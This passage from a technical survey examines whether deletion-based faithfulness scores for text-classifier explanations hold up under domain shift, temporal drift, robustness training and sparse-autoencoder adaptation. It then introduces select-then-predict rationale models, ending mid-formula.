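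### One architecture and one kind of task

The study tested explanations only for BERT-base classifiers. It also tested classifiers that predict from a rationale alone, but that experiment measured accuracy. Crothers and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with similar accuracy can respond very differently to missing words, so the size and even the direction of the changes could differ for another network. All five attribution methods use values from inside the network. The study did not include deletion-based methods such as LIME and occlusion.

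The twelve pairs are also not fully independent, because each in-domain score is the reference for two of them. An unusually low in-domain score therefore produces two apparent rises. The Yelp classifier had the lowest in-domain comprehensiveness for the random baseline, 0.12, and comprehensiveness rose for every method on both of its unfamiliar collections. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) reused the six collections and the random baseline, but its figures for ordinary classifiers appear to be reprinted from the 2022 study, so they do not independently confirm that study's results.

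Chrysostomou and Aletras used only collections of reviews and classifiers that predict sentiment, to keep other conditions comparable. Words such as "good" and "amazing" express approval in nearly any review, so a sentiment classifier can still rely on them when the subject changes. A classifier of news topics or medical reports may have far fewer words that keep their meaning across sources.

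## Tests on later text, with more robust classifiers and on language models

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, extended the tests beyond sentiment to news topics and fact-checking. They kept the source of the texts fixed and changed only the date.

### Text written after the training period

For each of six datasets, the researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on older texts and used one test set from the same years as the training data and two from successive later periods. They compared the five attribution methods from the out-of-domain study with three more: LIME, GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP. GradientSHAP averages gradients over several baseline inputs instead of using one, and DeepLiftSHAP does the same with DeepLift attributions.

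They used the normalized scores again, but divided each by the score of random words. A ratio of 2 means that a method scored twice as high as random words, and a ratio below 1 means that it did worse. The table gives the ratios for scaled attention. Each cell lists the same-period result, then the two later ones.

| Dataset | Training texts until | Test texts until | Macro F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
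|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | Dec 2006 | Feb 2008 | 89.1 / 87.5 / 85.5 | 1.51 / 1.48 / 1.49 | 2.95 / 2.96 / 3.08 |
| X-FACT (short factual claims) | Aug 2016 | Nov 2018 | 38.2 / 37.4 / 38.2 | 1.16 / 1.15 / 1.14 | 1.64 / 1.74 / 1.58 |
| FactCheck (misinformation) | May 2019 | July 2021 | 71.1 / 70.6 / 73.5 | 2.80 / 1.15 / 1.26 | 2.85 / 0.99 / 1.06 |
| Amazon music reviews | May 2016 | Sept 2018 | 69.3 / 63.7 / 58.2 | 1.31 / 1.19 / 1.16 | 2.71 / 2.63 / 2.52 |
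| Amazon pantry reviews | July 2017 | Oct 2018 | 69.6 / 68.2 / 68.1 | 2.18 / 2.14 / 2.06 | 2.14 / 2.13 / 2.12 |
| Yelp reviews | Dec 2018 | Jan 2022 | 60.3 / 59.2 / 61.0 | 2.16 / 2.39 / 2.39 | 2.52 / 2.30 / 2.27 |

The scores did not fall along with F1. Zhao and colleagues had expected them to, because a less accurate classifier should also be less confident and the scores depend on its probabilities. On music reviews, F1 fell by 11 points but the comprehensiveness ratio fell by only 7%. On FactCheck, F1 was higher on the newest texts than on the same-period ones, while the comprehensiveness ratio dropped from 2.85 to 1.06.

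Each attribution method has 24 results on later text, from six datasets, two periods and two scores. Scaled attention scored above 1 in 23 of them and plain attention in 21, but DeepLift did so in only nine and GradientSHAP in only five. GradientSHAP never beat random words on sufficiency. According to the paper, input times gradient and integrated gradients also beat random words in most cases, but LIME did not. The paper describes scaled attention as far above random in all settings, but its FactCheck results contradict this.

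Across all eight methods, the comprehensiveness ratio was higher on later text than on same-period text in 35 of 96 comparisons and lower in 54. The sufficiency ratio was higher in 42 and lower in 46. Similarly, in the out-of-domain results, comprehensiveness in excess of random fell more often than it rose, although raw comprehensiveness mostly rose.

FactCheck accounts for many of the falls. On its later texts, the comprehensiveness ratios of all eight methods lay between 0.83 and 1.18, compared with 0.96 to 2.85 on same-period texts. Random deletions may have begun to change the predictions much more, since it would be surprising if so many methods had become unfaithful at once. A normalized score can't exceed 1, so if random words score 0.7, no method can have a ratio above about 1.4. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the method's score fell or the random score rose.

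In the paper's examples, scaled attention often highlighted "web", "site" and "published" in the older FactCheck texts, and "video", "social" and "post" in the newest ones. Zhao and colleagues think the highlights reflect a change in how misinformation spreads. That is plausible, but on the newest texts scaled attention scored hardly better than random words on comprehensiveness.

The choice of training texts sometimes mattered more than the passage of time. The researchers also trained classifiers on texts from the whole period and tested them on texts from that same period. With this training, scaled attention had a sufficiency ratio of 3.19 and a comprehensiveness ratio of 1.61 on music reviews. The classifier trained only on older texts had ratios of 1.31 and 2.71 when tested on texts from its own training period. Training on the whole period therefore gave a higher sufficiency ratio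 and a lower comprehensiveness ratio, and both differences are far larger than the change over the following two years.

### A second reader for the rationales

Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is not trustworthy on later text, and they have doubts about it on same-period text too. They gave a second classifier only the 20% of tokens an attribution method ranks highest, and measured how well it reproduced the predictions the original classifier made from the full text. If a rationale is sufficient, the second classifier should usually make the same prediction.

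DeepLift's rationales consistently worked better than those from input times gradient, even though input times gradient had better sufficiency. On the later Yelp reviews, the second classifier matched about 80% of the original predictions with DeepLift's rationales and only 55% with those from input times gradient. In some cases DeepLift's rationales even worked better than those from scaled attention, which had much better sufficiency.

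The two tests do conflict, which shows that a low sufficiency score doesn't necessarily mean the rationale lacks useful evidence. But the conflict doesn't prove that DeepLift is the more faithful method. Sufficiency measures how the original classifier responds to the extract, while the new test measures how much another model can learn from it. This second classifier has trained on short extracts, so it can use information that the original classifier might miss in such an unfamiliar input. The choice of words can also reveal the answer, because the attribution method picks them after the original classifier has read the whole text and made its prediction.

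### Training classifiers to be less sensitive

Instead of changing the text, Li and colleagues changed the classifier. Their training method, REGEX, adds three penalties to ordinary fine-tuning:

- Input gradient regularization penalizes large gradients with respect to the word embeddings, so that a small change to a word has less effect on the training loss.
- Virtual adversarial training searches for a tiny change to the embeddings that alters the output as much as possible, and penalizes the resulting difference.
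- Explanation-guided training masks the 15% of tokens that integrated gradients ranks lowest. It then pushes the model's attention, on both the original and the masked text, towards the integrated-gradients scores.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gradient}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

and training takes about 2.1 times as long. The classifiers did become harder to mislead. An attack that alters names in IMDB reviews succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% for an ordinary classifier.

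Li and colleagues tested REGEX on the same review collections and pairs as the out-of-domain study and report better sufficiency and comprehensiveness in most settings. Some gains are very large. For the classifier trained and tested on instrument reviews, scaled attention's sufficiency rose from 0.34 to 0.82. But the sufficiency of random words also rose, from 0.16 to 0.52, and no training method can make random words more faithful. Subtracting the random-word scores leaves a rise from 0.18 to 0.30, which is a quarter of the original 0.48-point gain.

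The next table shows the results of this subtraction for all the attribution methods. In each cell, the first number is the average change in the score from ordinary training to REGEX, and the second is the average change in the score's excess over random. The averages cover in-domain and out-of-domain tests, except those of the pantry classifier on music reviews.

| Method | Sufficiency, film and restaurant reviews | Sufficiency, Amazon reviews | Comprehensiveness, film and restaurant reviews | Comprehensiveness, Amazon reviews |
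|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.27 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.27 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.16 |
| Attention | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.16 → 0.18 | −0.09 → −0.03 |
| DeepLift | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.52 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Input times gradient | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.31 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.15 | −0.05 → 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.13 → 0.15 | −0.06 → 0.00 |

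Nearly all of the gain remains on film and restaurant reviews, but on Amazon reviews the gain in sufficiency almost disappears for every method except DeepLift. Random words there had higher sufficiency in all eight tests and lower comprehensiveness in seven. Both changes are consistent with a classifier that has become less sensitive to missing words, as the robustness penalties should make it.

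Subtracting the random score may understate how well REGEX does, however. Of the 34 sufficiency scores for scaled attention and DeepLift, 15 lie between 0.81 and 0.83, and none is higher. If the paper uses the ERASER formula's averaging, the maximum is 5/6, or about 0.83. On instrument reviews, scaled attention would then be about 96% of the way from the random score to the maximum. With ordinary training, it was about 28% of the way, taking the maximum as 0.8, which appears to apply to the older scores. So the same scores can be read as a modest improvement or a nearly perfect result, depending on how one adjusts for the random score.

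There is also some independent evidence that the explanations improved, from a test that deletes no words. Li and colleagues trained classifiers from different random starting points and compared the 25% of tokens that scaled attention ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.41 to 0.56 with REGEX and 0.33 to 0.44 with ordinary training. However, more consistent highlights are not necessarily more faithful, and REGEX may just have made the classifiers more alike.

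Most of the improvement came from the robustness penalties. On SST, removing both lowered scaled attention's comprehensiveness from 0.56 to 0.33, while removing only the explanation-guided part lowered it to 0.54. The paper did not repeat this comparison out of domain. On Amazon reviews, matching attention to integrated gradients could hardly have helped much. For the classifier trained and tested on pantry reviews, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.17, compared with 0.15 for random words.

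### Are REGEX scores higher in domain?

Li and colleagues' results only partly support their statement that both scores are higher in domain than out of domain, except for Yelp. For the classifier trained on SST, scaled attention's comprehensiveness was 0.56 on SST and 0.75 on IMDB, and the other four methods also scored higher on IMDB. Comprehensiveness was higher out of domain in 29 of 55 comparisons and lower in 25. Without the classifier trained on Yelp, it was higher in 22 and lower in 22. Sufficiency fits the statement better, since it was lower out of domain in 29 comparisons and higher in 15.

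Ordinary classifiers had shown a similar split between the two scores, but for them the comprehensiveness of random words rose in nearly every out-of-domain pair. With REGEX it rose in five of 11 pairs and fell in five. For the SST classifier on IMDB, the comprehensiveness of random words fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while that of scaled attention rose by 0.19. A general rise in sensitivity to deletion can't explain that increase, although a difference in length or in how many words the classifier uses still could.

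### Explaining features inside a language model

Research on distribution shift has also extended to the internal workings of language models. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that describe a model's hidden activations (the lists of numbers it computes at one of its layers) as combinations of learned "features". A feature might respond to nationalities, for example. These tools explain the model through its internal features and do not assign importance to the words in the input.

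The tools are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. An encoder turns the activations into feature strengths $z$, most of which are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations $h$ from them:

$$\hat{h} = W z + b$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that one feature represents, and $W$ is called the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, while a transcoder takes the input of one of the model's processing blocks and predicts that block's output.

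The dictionary learns its directions from ordinary training text. On other text, the model's activations may lie mostly along different directions. To measure the mismatch, Lim and colleagues find the $r$ directions that carry most of the activations' size on the new text and the $r$ main directions of the dictionary. They write each set as a projection matrix, $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$, and define the faithfulness gap as

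$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the matrix entries. With a single direction on each side, the gap is $\sqrt{2}\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is zero if they coincide and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. For $r$ directions, the largest possible gap is $\sqrt{2r}$.

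Lim and colleagues prove that the gap puts an upper limit on how much more of the activations the dictionary's main directions miss than the best possible set of $r$ directions would. The definition of the gap doesn't refer to the model's output, so "faithfulness" is too strong a word for what the gap measures.

Their method changes only the decoder, not the language model or the encoder. It first rotates the dictionary onto the directions that are active on the new text, then refits the decoder on about 2,000 unlabelled activations, with penalties that keep it near the rotated version. Each feature therefore responds to a text as strongly as before, but now represents a different direction. This takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for the larger Pythia-1.4B, not counting the search for good settings.

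To test the result, the researchers remove the 32 most important features and measure how far the model's score for the target token falls. They divide this drop by the difference between the score with all features and the score with none, and call the ratio normalized comprehensiveness. It can exceed 1 because the remaining features may lower the target token's score. The table gives the results for transcoders before and after adaptation.

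| Text | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out text from the training source | 1.01 → 1.11 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Newer web text | 1.02 → 1.49 | 1.09 → 1.35 |
| Financial filings | 1.03 → 1.62 | 0.83 → 1.65 |
| Prompts that induce false answers | 0.74 → 0.96 | 1.02 → 1.69 |

Adaptation raised the score everywhere, and more on unfamiliar text. But before adaptation, the scores were lower on unfamiliar text than on familiar text in only one of the six comparisons. That is little evidence of the problem the paper presents adaptation as repairing, which is that explanations become less faithful under distribution shift. Scores also often rose on unfamiliar text in the word-deletion tests. The comparisons include no randomly chosen features, so we can't tell whether removing any 32 features would also have had a larger effect on unfamiliar text.

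In an experiment with GPT-2 on the last set of prompts, rotating the dictionary without refitting it reduced the gap from 7.63 out of a possible 8 to zero, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without the rotation left a gap of 5.88 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.85. The full method left a gap of 1.59 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.96. Lim and colleagues conclude that aligning the directions isn't enough by itself. A smaller faithfulness gap is therefore not evidence of a more faithful explanation, at least as deletion measures faithfulness.

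Two features of the set-up favor the adapted version. The researchers chose its settings partly by their comprehensiveness on separate prompts from the same source. They also measured all the scores with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones, so changing the decoder changes both the computation being tested and its explanation. With a sparse autoencoder on the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation raised comprehensiveness only from 0.789 to 0.794.

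### Data in tables, and newer text classifiers

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) found the decline that researchers had expected for text, but in tables of card transactions. He trained a fraud detector once and applied it to four later periods. In each transaction, he replaced the five most important features with typical values and measured the relative change in the detector's score. That change shrank by 9.1%, from 0.0349 to 0.0317. The old detector's explanations, when used for detectors retrained on newer data, had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh explanations. Replacing a number with a typical value differs from deleting a word, so the result is weak evidence about the direction to expect for text.

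As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly repeated the out-of-domain deletion tests with newer text classifiers. The scores are still used, for example in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which applies the same normalized formulas to human-rights cases. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares BERT, ModernBERT and two generative models within and across domains, but uses rationales to improve training. BERT was the only model that improved in both settings when rationales guided its attention, and it improved more across domains.

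*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) comes closer in its set-up. It trains ModernBERT on one clinical dataset and analyses explanations from the model's last layer on that dataset and a second one. Accuracy on the two-class task was 72% on the first dataset and about 55% on the second, so the explanations on the second come from a classifier that is often wrong there.

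*SIFT* (2026) tests whether detectors of unfaithful explanations in the reasoning that language models write out still work after a shift in domain, model or language. Under each kind of shift, every existing detector lost at least 0.15 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet more than 80% of the disagreement between a detector's verdicts came from random variation between runs, not from the shift. Neither the study of later text nor the one of out-of-domain reviews gives standard deviations for its deletion scores, so anyone repeating them would also need to measure variation between runs.

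## Why the scores change when the text changes

Deletion scores can differ between film and restaurant reviews even if the explanations are equally faithful on both. Some possible causes follow from the formulas, published scores allow a partial check of others, and the rest are conjecture.

### Lower confidence

A less confident prediction narrows the gap between the full-text and blank-text probabilities, by which normalized comprehensiveness divides the drop. Suppose the blank text gets a probability of 0.50 and deleting the rationale lowers the probability by 0.15. With a full-text confidence of 0.95 or 0.75, the scores are

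$$\frac{0.15}{0.95 - 0.50} = 0.33 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.15}{0.75 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

The score nearly doubles although the deletion had the same effect.

Deleting tokens can lower the probability about as much for an unsure classifier as for a confident one, even though the unsure one has less probability to lose, because softmax flattens out near 100%. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two output scores, which is 2.94 at 95% confidence and 1.10 at 75%. Removing a third of that difference lowers the probability by 0.073 at 95% and 0.075 at 75%, which gives normalized scores of 0.16 and 0.30. If every token contributed equally, deleting a random third of the text would have the same effect, so the random baseline would rise as well.

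Sufficiency moves the other way. When no clamp takes effect, normalized sufficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the drop to the same gap. If confidence drops by 0.15 when the classifier sees only the rationale, the score is 0.67 when full-text confidence is 95% and 0.40 when it is 75%. In seven of the twelve out-of-domain pairs, random words had higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

All of this follows from the formulas, but it matters only if confidence really falls on unfamiliar text. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines confidence as the probability of the predicted class, and calls a classifier calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) measures departures from this with the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into groups by confidence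 and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions $b_k$ in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(k) - \text{conf}(k)\big|$$

Lower accuracy is not enough to show that a classifier's confidence fell. If accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, the classifier is overconfident, and its denominators don't shrink. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes overconfidence on out-of-distribution data as a problem of fine-tuned language models.

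Chrysostomou and Aletras published calibration errors for the classifiers in their out-of-domain study. The error was higher out of domain in eight pairs and lower in four. Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than this error. For the film and restaurant reviews, the table adds the calibration error to F1 to give an approximate upper limit on average confidence. F1 is close to accuracy for these reviews because the classes are almost equal in size.

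| Trained on → tested on | F1 | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST → SST** | 90.1 | 4.4 | 94.5 |
| SST → IMDB | 84.3 | 7.1 | 91.4 |
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 4.2 | 92.1 |
| **IMDB → IMDB** | 91.1 | 4.7 | 95.8 |
| IMDB → SST | 85.8 | 5.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 0.9 | 91.9 |
| **Yelp → Yelp** | 96.9 | 2.2 | 99.1 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 8.5 | 95.3 |
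| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 7.9 | 96.5 |

If the classifiers were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was at these maximum values and fell by 2 to 4 points out of domain. That fall looks too small to explain much of the change in scores. With a blank prediction of 50%, the IMDB classifier's average gap would shrink from about 46 points to 42 on SST. This would magnify a given drop by 10%, but the comprehensiveness of random words rose by 69%.

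However, the formula divides each text's drop by that text's gap before averaging, so a few low-confidence predictions can change the average a lot. If deletion lowers the probability by 0.04 in every review and all predictions have 95% confidence, the average score is 0.09. If one review in ten has 55% confidence instead, average confidence falls only to 91%, but the average score rises to 0.16. The published averages don't show how many such reviews there were, so the contribution of confidence remains unmeasured.

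Lower confidence might also explain why the comprehensiveness of random words rose when the IMDB classifier was tested on Yelp reviews, although F1 hardly changed. The calibration error fell from 4.7 to 0.9, which would happen if an overconfident classifier became less confident without making more mistakes. However, the sufficiency of random words rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35, whereas lower confidence would have reduced it by shrinking the denominator.

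The gap also depends on the predicted class. If a blank text gets a 70% probability of being positive, a positive prediction with 95% confidence has a gap of 0.25, and a negative prediction with the same confidence has a gap of 0.65. A new source with more positive reviews could then change the average score even if confidence stayed the same. Crothers and colleagues warn that outputs on nearly empty texts are hard to predict and may not be symmetric between classes.

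### Short and long texts

The top 2% of an 18-word sentence is about a third of a word, while the top 2% of a 250-word review is five words. The published results indicate that the out-of-domain study always deleted at least one token. Two random rankings that each select one token from a 17-token sentence agree about 6% of the time, and the reported agreement for SST sentences at the 2% setting is 6% to 7%. For IMDB and Yelp reviews it is 2%, as expected when 2% of the text is selected. In a related experiment in Chrysostomou's thesis, searching SST sentences in steps of 2% gave the same results as searching one token at a time.

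Because of rounding, the step labelled 2% removes about 6% of a typical SST sentence. This inflates scores on short texts only slightly. When the IMDB classifier was tested on SST, random comprehensiveness at this step rose from 0.05 to 0.16. Even if rounding caused that entire rise, it would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.11 increase in the overall score, which appears to average five steps. At 20% deletion, where rounding matters little, the random score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. Rounding also can't explain why the Yelp classifier's random score at 2% rose from 0.02 to 0.07 on IMDB, because both collections contain long reviews.

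Length may affect the scores more through the number of words available to delete. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much scaled attention exceeds random in comprehensiveness when 10% of the tokens are deleted.

| Test texts (average tokens) | Classifier trained on the same source | Classifiers trained on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| SST (17) | 0.26 | IMDB 0.25, Yelp 0.10 |
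| Yelp (153) | 0.10 | SST 0.41, IMDB 0.40 |
| IMDB (247) | 0.45 | SST 0.50, Yelp 0.22 |
| Pantry (24) | 0.30 | Music 0.33, Instruments 0.33 |
| Music (38) | 0.23 | Pantry 0.29, Instruments 0.29 |
| Instruments (65) | 0.35 | Music 0.38, Pantry 0.41 |

The excess depends more on the test collection than on whether the classifier was trained on it, except for the Yelp classifier, whose excess is low on every collection. The SST and IMDB classifiers both have an excess of about 0.25 on SST, 0.40 on Yelp and 0.45 to 0.50 on IMDB. Explanations therefore seem to improve when the SST classifier is tested on IMDB, and to get worse when the IMDB classifier is tested on SST.

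The data show this dependence on the test collection, but the idea that length causes it is a conjecture. Length is a plausible cause for the film and restaurant reviews, since 10% of an IMDB review is about 25 tokens, enough for a good ranking to remove most of the evidence, while 10% of an SST sentence is one or two. It fits the Amazon reviews less well, because pantry reviews are shorter than music reviews but have a higher excess. DeepLift's excess for the SST and IMDB classifiers was only 0.03 to 0.07 on all three collections and did not grow with length.

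### How the evidence is spread across the words

Edin and colleagues found that the highest and lowest possible scores differ between reviews even for a single classifier. These limits may also be systematically higher or lower on unfamiliar reviews, which is a plausible conjecture. For example, a film-review classifier might recognize only "terrible" as criticism in "The pasta was bland, the waiter was rude and the bill was terrible", while a film review of the same length might contain four words that it recognizes. A correct ranking would get a higher comprehensiveness score on the restaurant review, because deleting one word removes all the evidence.

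The random score changes with the text when words interact. If words contributed independently, it would stay the same, because deleting 10% of the words at random removes 10% of the evidence on average, wherever that evidence is. Deleting features in random order gives an average score of 0.42 in Edin and colleagues' OR model, where either feature of a pair is enough, and 0.83 in their AND model, where both are necessary. If unfamiliar reviews contain fewer redundant clues, classifiers may behave more like the AND model on them, which would raise the random score.

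### Deleting words from text that is already unfamiliar

In Crothers and colleagues' tests, masking words moved the representations of even familiar texts away from the original data. A restaurant review may already be some distance from a film-review classifier's training data, so the classifier's prediction for it might fall whichever words were masked.

This would explain why random comprehensiveness rose in ten of the twelve out-of-domain pairs, but so would lower confidence. Nobody has shown that masking disturbs a classifier more on out-of-domain text, so this cause is also a conjecture. Masking may even raise the classifier's confidence on reviews it already assigned to its default class, so an average over all reviews could hide opposite changes in the two classes.

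### Relying on different words

The last possible cause is that the classifier really does behave differently on the new text. For example, it may rely on "good" because it doesn't know "delicious". The deletion score may then change because "good" has a weaker effect, or because the classifier has fewer other clues. Chrysostomou and Aletras measured how much the highlights differ, but how much this affects the scores is unknown.

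Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence that attributions on unfamiliar text are informative in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. Using only ten labelled examples, they tried to predict which of two models with similar accuracy on familiar text would do better on a new kind of text. They created models that differed in a controlled way by adding small amounts of the new data when training RoBERTa models.

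Each test set was designed to expose a shortcut. In PAWS, a model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. "What factors cause a good person to become bad?" and "What factors cause a bad person to become good?" contain the same words but differ in meaning, so a model that only looks for shared words gets the pair wrong. The researchers therefore averaged the attributions of the swapped words. In the two HANS tests, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "Unless the doctors ran, the lawyers encouraged the scientists" does not imply "The doctors ran". In this case, the researchers used the attribution of "Unless".

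The attributions came from SHAP, which resembles LIME but uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among words. The table shows how often each approach ranked a pair of models correctly over hundreds of random samples of ten examples, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Models ranked by | PAWS | HANS, copied word sequences | HANS, copied clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution measure | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
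| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Confidence | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |

The best attribution measures did slightly better than accuracy, which suggests that attributions can reveal what a model relies on outside its training domain. But the researchers knew about the shortcuts when they designed those measures, and more general measures mostly did much worse. Checking the ten answers worked almost as well and required no theory about what might go wrong.

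Attributions were harder to use for ranking models with different architectures. A measure based on words shared by the two PAWS questions ranked one such pair of models correctly in 99.6% of samples and another pair in none. Singhal and colleagues conclude that attributions distinguish models strongly, but not always in line with the models' accuracy. A correct ranking doesn't prove that the attributions were faithful for every word.

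On PAWS, ranking models by confidence was right only 9.2% of the time, so the less accurate model was usually the more confident one. This result compares models rather than domains, but it is relevant to the deletion formulas because it is another reason not to infer lower confidence from lower accuracy.

### What a random baseline corrects

The cause of a score change determines whether to subtract the random score or divide by it. Suppose a method's rationale lowers the probability by 0.15 and a random one lowers it by 0.05. Dividing these drops by a gap of 0.45 gives normalized scores of 0.33 and 0.11. If lower confidence reduces the gap to 0.25, the scores become 0.60 and 0.20. The method still scores three times as high as random words, but its excess over random has grown from 0.22 to 0.40. Dividing by the random score therefore removes the effect of the smaller gap, which subtracting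 does not.

The opposite happens if every deletion on unfamiliar text adds 0.10 to the normalized score, whichever words are deleted. The scores rise from 0.33 and 0.11 to 0.43 and 0.21, so the excess stays at 0.22 but the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.

| Possible cause | Basis | Subtracting the random score | Dividing by the random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller denominator, same drops | derived; size unknown | leaves the effect | removes it |
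| Same extra drop after any deletion | conjectured | removes it | leaves the effect |
| Rounding on short texts | inferred from published results; small | may leave part of it | may leave part of it |
| Number of words available to delete | conjectured from published scores | leaves the effect | leaves the effect |
| Evidence concentrated in fewer words | derived for simple models; conjectured out of domain | leaves the effect | leaves the effect |
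| Reliance on different words | measured; effect on scores unknown | leaves the effect | leaves the effect |

A correction shouldn't remove the effect of relying on different words, because it belongs to the classifier's behaviour on the new text.

Dividing does not fully correct for lower confidence, even when nothing else changes, because softmax changes the drops as well as the denominator. Suppose a method's rationale always removes 60% of the difference between the two output scores and a random one removes 20%. As confidence falls from 95% to 75%, the ratio of the normalized scores falls from 5.1 to 3.3, while their difference rises from 0.33 to 0.39. The explanation therefore looks less faithful by the ratio and more faithful by the difference, although the rationale removes the same share of the evidence in both cases.

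### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate most of these causes by testing one film-review classifier on film and restaurant reviews of about 50 tokens each. Deleting the same number of tokens from every review would rule out rounding and differences in length. Training the classifier from several random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance.

For every review, the researchers would record the classifier's probability for the full text, for the text after each deletion, and for a blank text. They could then compare film and restaurant reviews that have the same predicted class and similar probabilities for the full and blank texts. If the difference in scores disappears, confidence or the mix of classes probably caused it.

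To measure how much masking itself disturbs the classifier, researchers could insert a meaningless filler token into random training texts, independently of the label. The classifier should learn to ignore it. They would then insert the same token into the test reviews and mask only that token. Because the token carries no evidence about the label, a larger change in the prediction on restaurant reviews than on film reviews would mean that masking itself is more disruptive on restaurant reviews.

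Edin and colleagues' beam search would find the highest and lowest possible score for each review. At the speed they reported, running it on 1,000 50-token reviews from each source would take a little over eight hours per classifier. If rescaling to these limits removed a difference in scores, that would suggest the difference came from how the evidence is spread across the words.

Planting tokens in both kinds of review would also test faithfulness directly. If an attribution method finds the tokens less often in restaurant reviews, even though the classifier still follows the planted rule, its explanations are less faithful there, at least for this simple rule.

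Matching reviews by confidence would exclude many of the restaurant reviews that are hardest for the classifier, so the researchers should also report the unmatched results and how many reviews they left out.

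## Classifiers trained to rely on the highlighted words

The tests so far score an explanation after an ordinary classifier has processed the whole text. Select-then-predict models instead make the explanation part of the classifier. An extractor picks some of the words, and a predictor assigns the label from those words alone. No other word can influence the predictor directly, whether the text is a film review or a restaurant review.

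### How the extractor chooses

Such a model is hard to train because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice. Gradients don't pass through a choice of this kind, so the extractor can't learn from the predictor's errors in the usual way. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, solve this with HardKuma, a random mask value that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. The extractor outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, for each word. The model then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

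$$k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)\,k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

where $l$ is slightly below 0 and $r$ slightly above 1, for example −0.1 and 1.1. The word's embedding is multiplied by $z$. If $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $t = -0.06$ and therefore $z = 0$, which removes the word. A draw of $u = 0.5$ gives $z = 0.58$, which keeps it at reduced strength. With these settings the model drops the word 16% of the time, keeps all of it 21% of the time and keeps part of it otherwise.

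$z$ varies smoothly with $a$ and $b$ between the two limits, so developers can train the extractor and the predictor together. The chance that a word is dropped has a simple formula, so they can steer the model towards a chosen rationale length. After training, the model uses the most likely of the three outcomes for each word, so some highlighted words may still reach the predictor at reduced strength. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma was 45.8% accurate with about 40% of the words, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that read all of them.

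*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRESH, a method that avoids joint training. FRESH fine-tunes a classifier on full texts and computes attributions for it. It then cuts every text down to its $K$ highest-scoring tokens or its highest-scoring unbroken span, and trains a new classifier on these extracts alone. The attributions need not be faithful to the first classifier, because users receive only the second classifier's predictions. With 30% of each text, FRESH reached a macro F1 of 0.94 on long film reviews, compared with 0.95 for the full text. With 20% of each SST sentence, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.90.

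An extract can score highly without being very informative. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify long film reviews from unbroken spans of text. People were right 92% of the time with the spans FRESH chose and 84% of the time with randomly chosen ones.

SPECTRA, by Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removes the randomness from joint training. The extractor gives each word a score $s_i$, and the model finds the mask that maximizes

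$$\sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_i z_i z_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i^2 \qquad \text{with } 0 \le z_i \le 1 \text{ and } \sum_i z_i \le B$$

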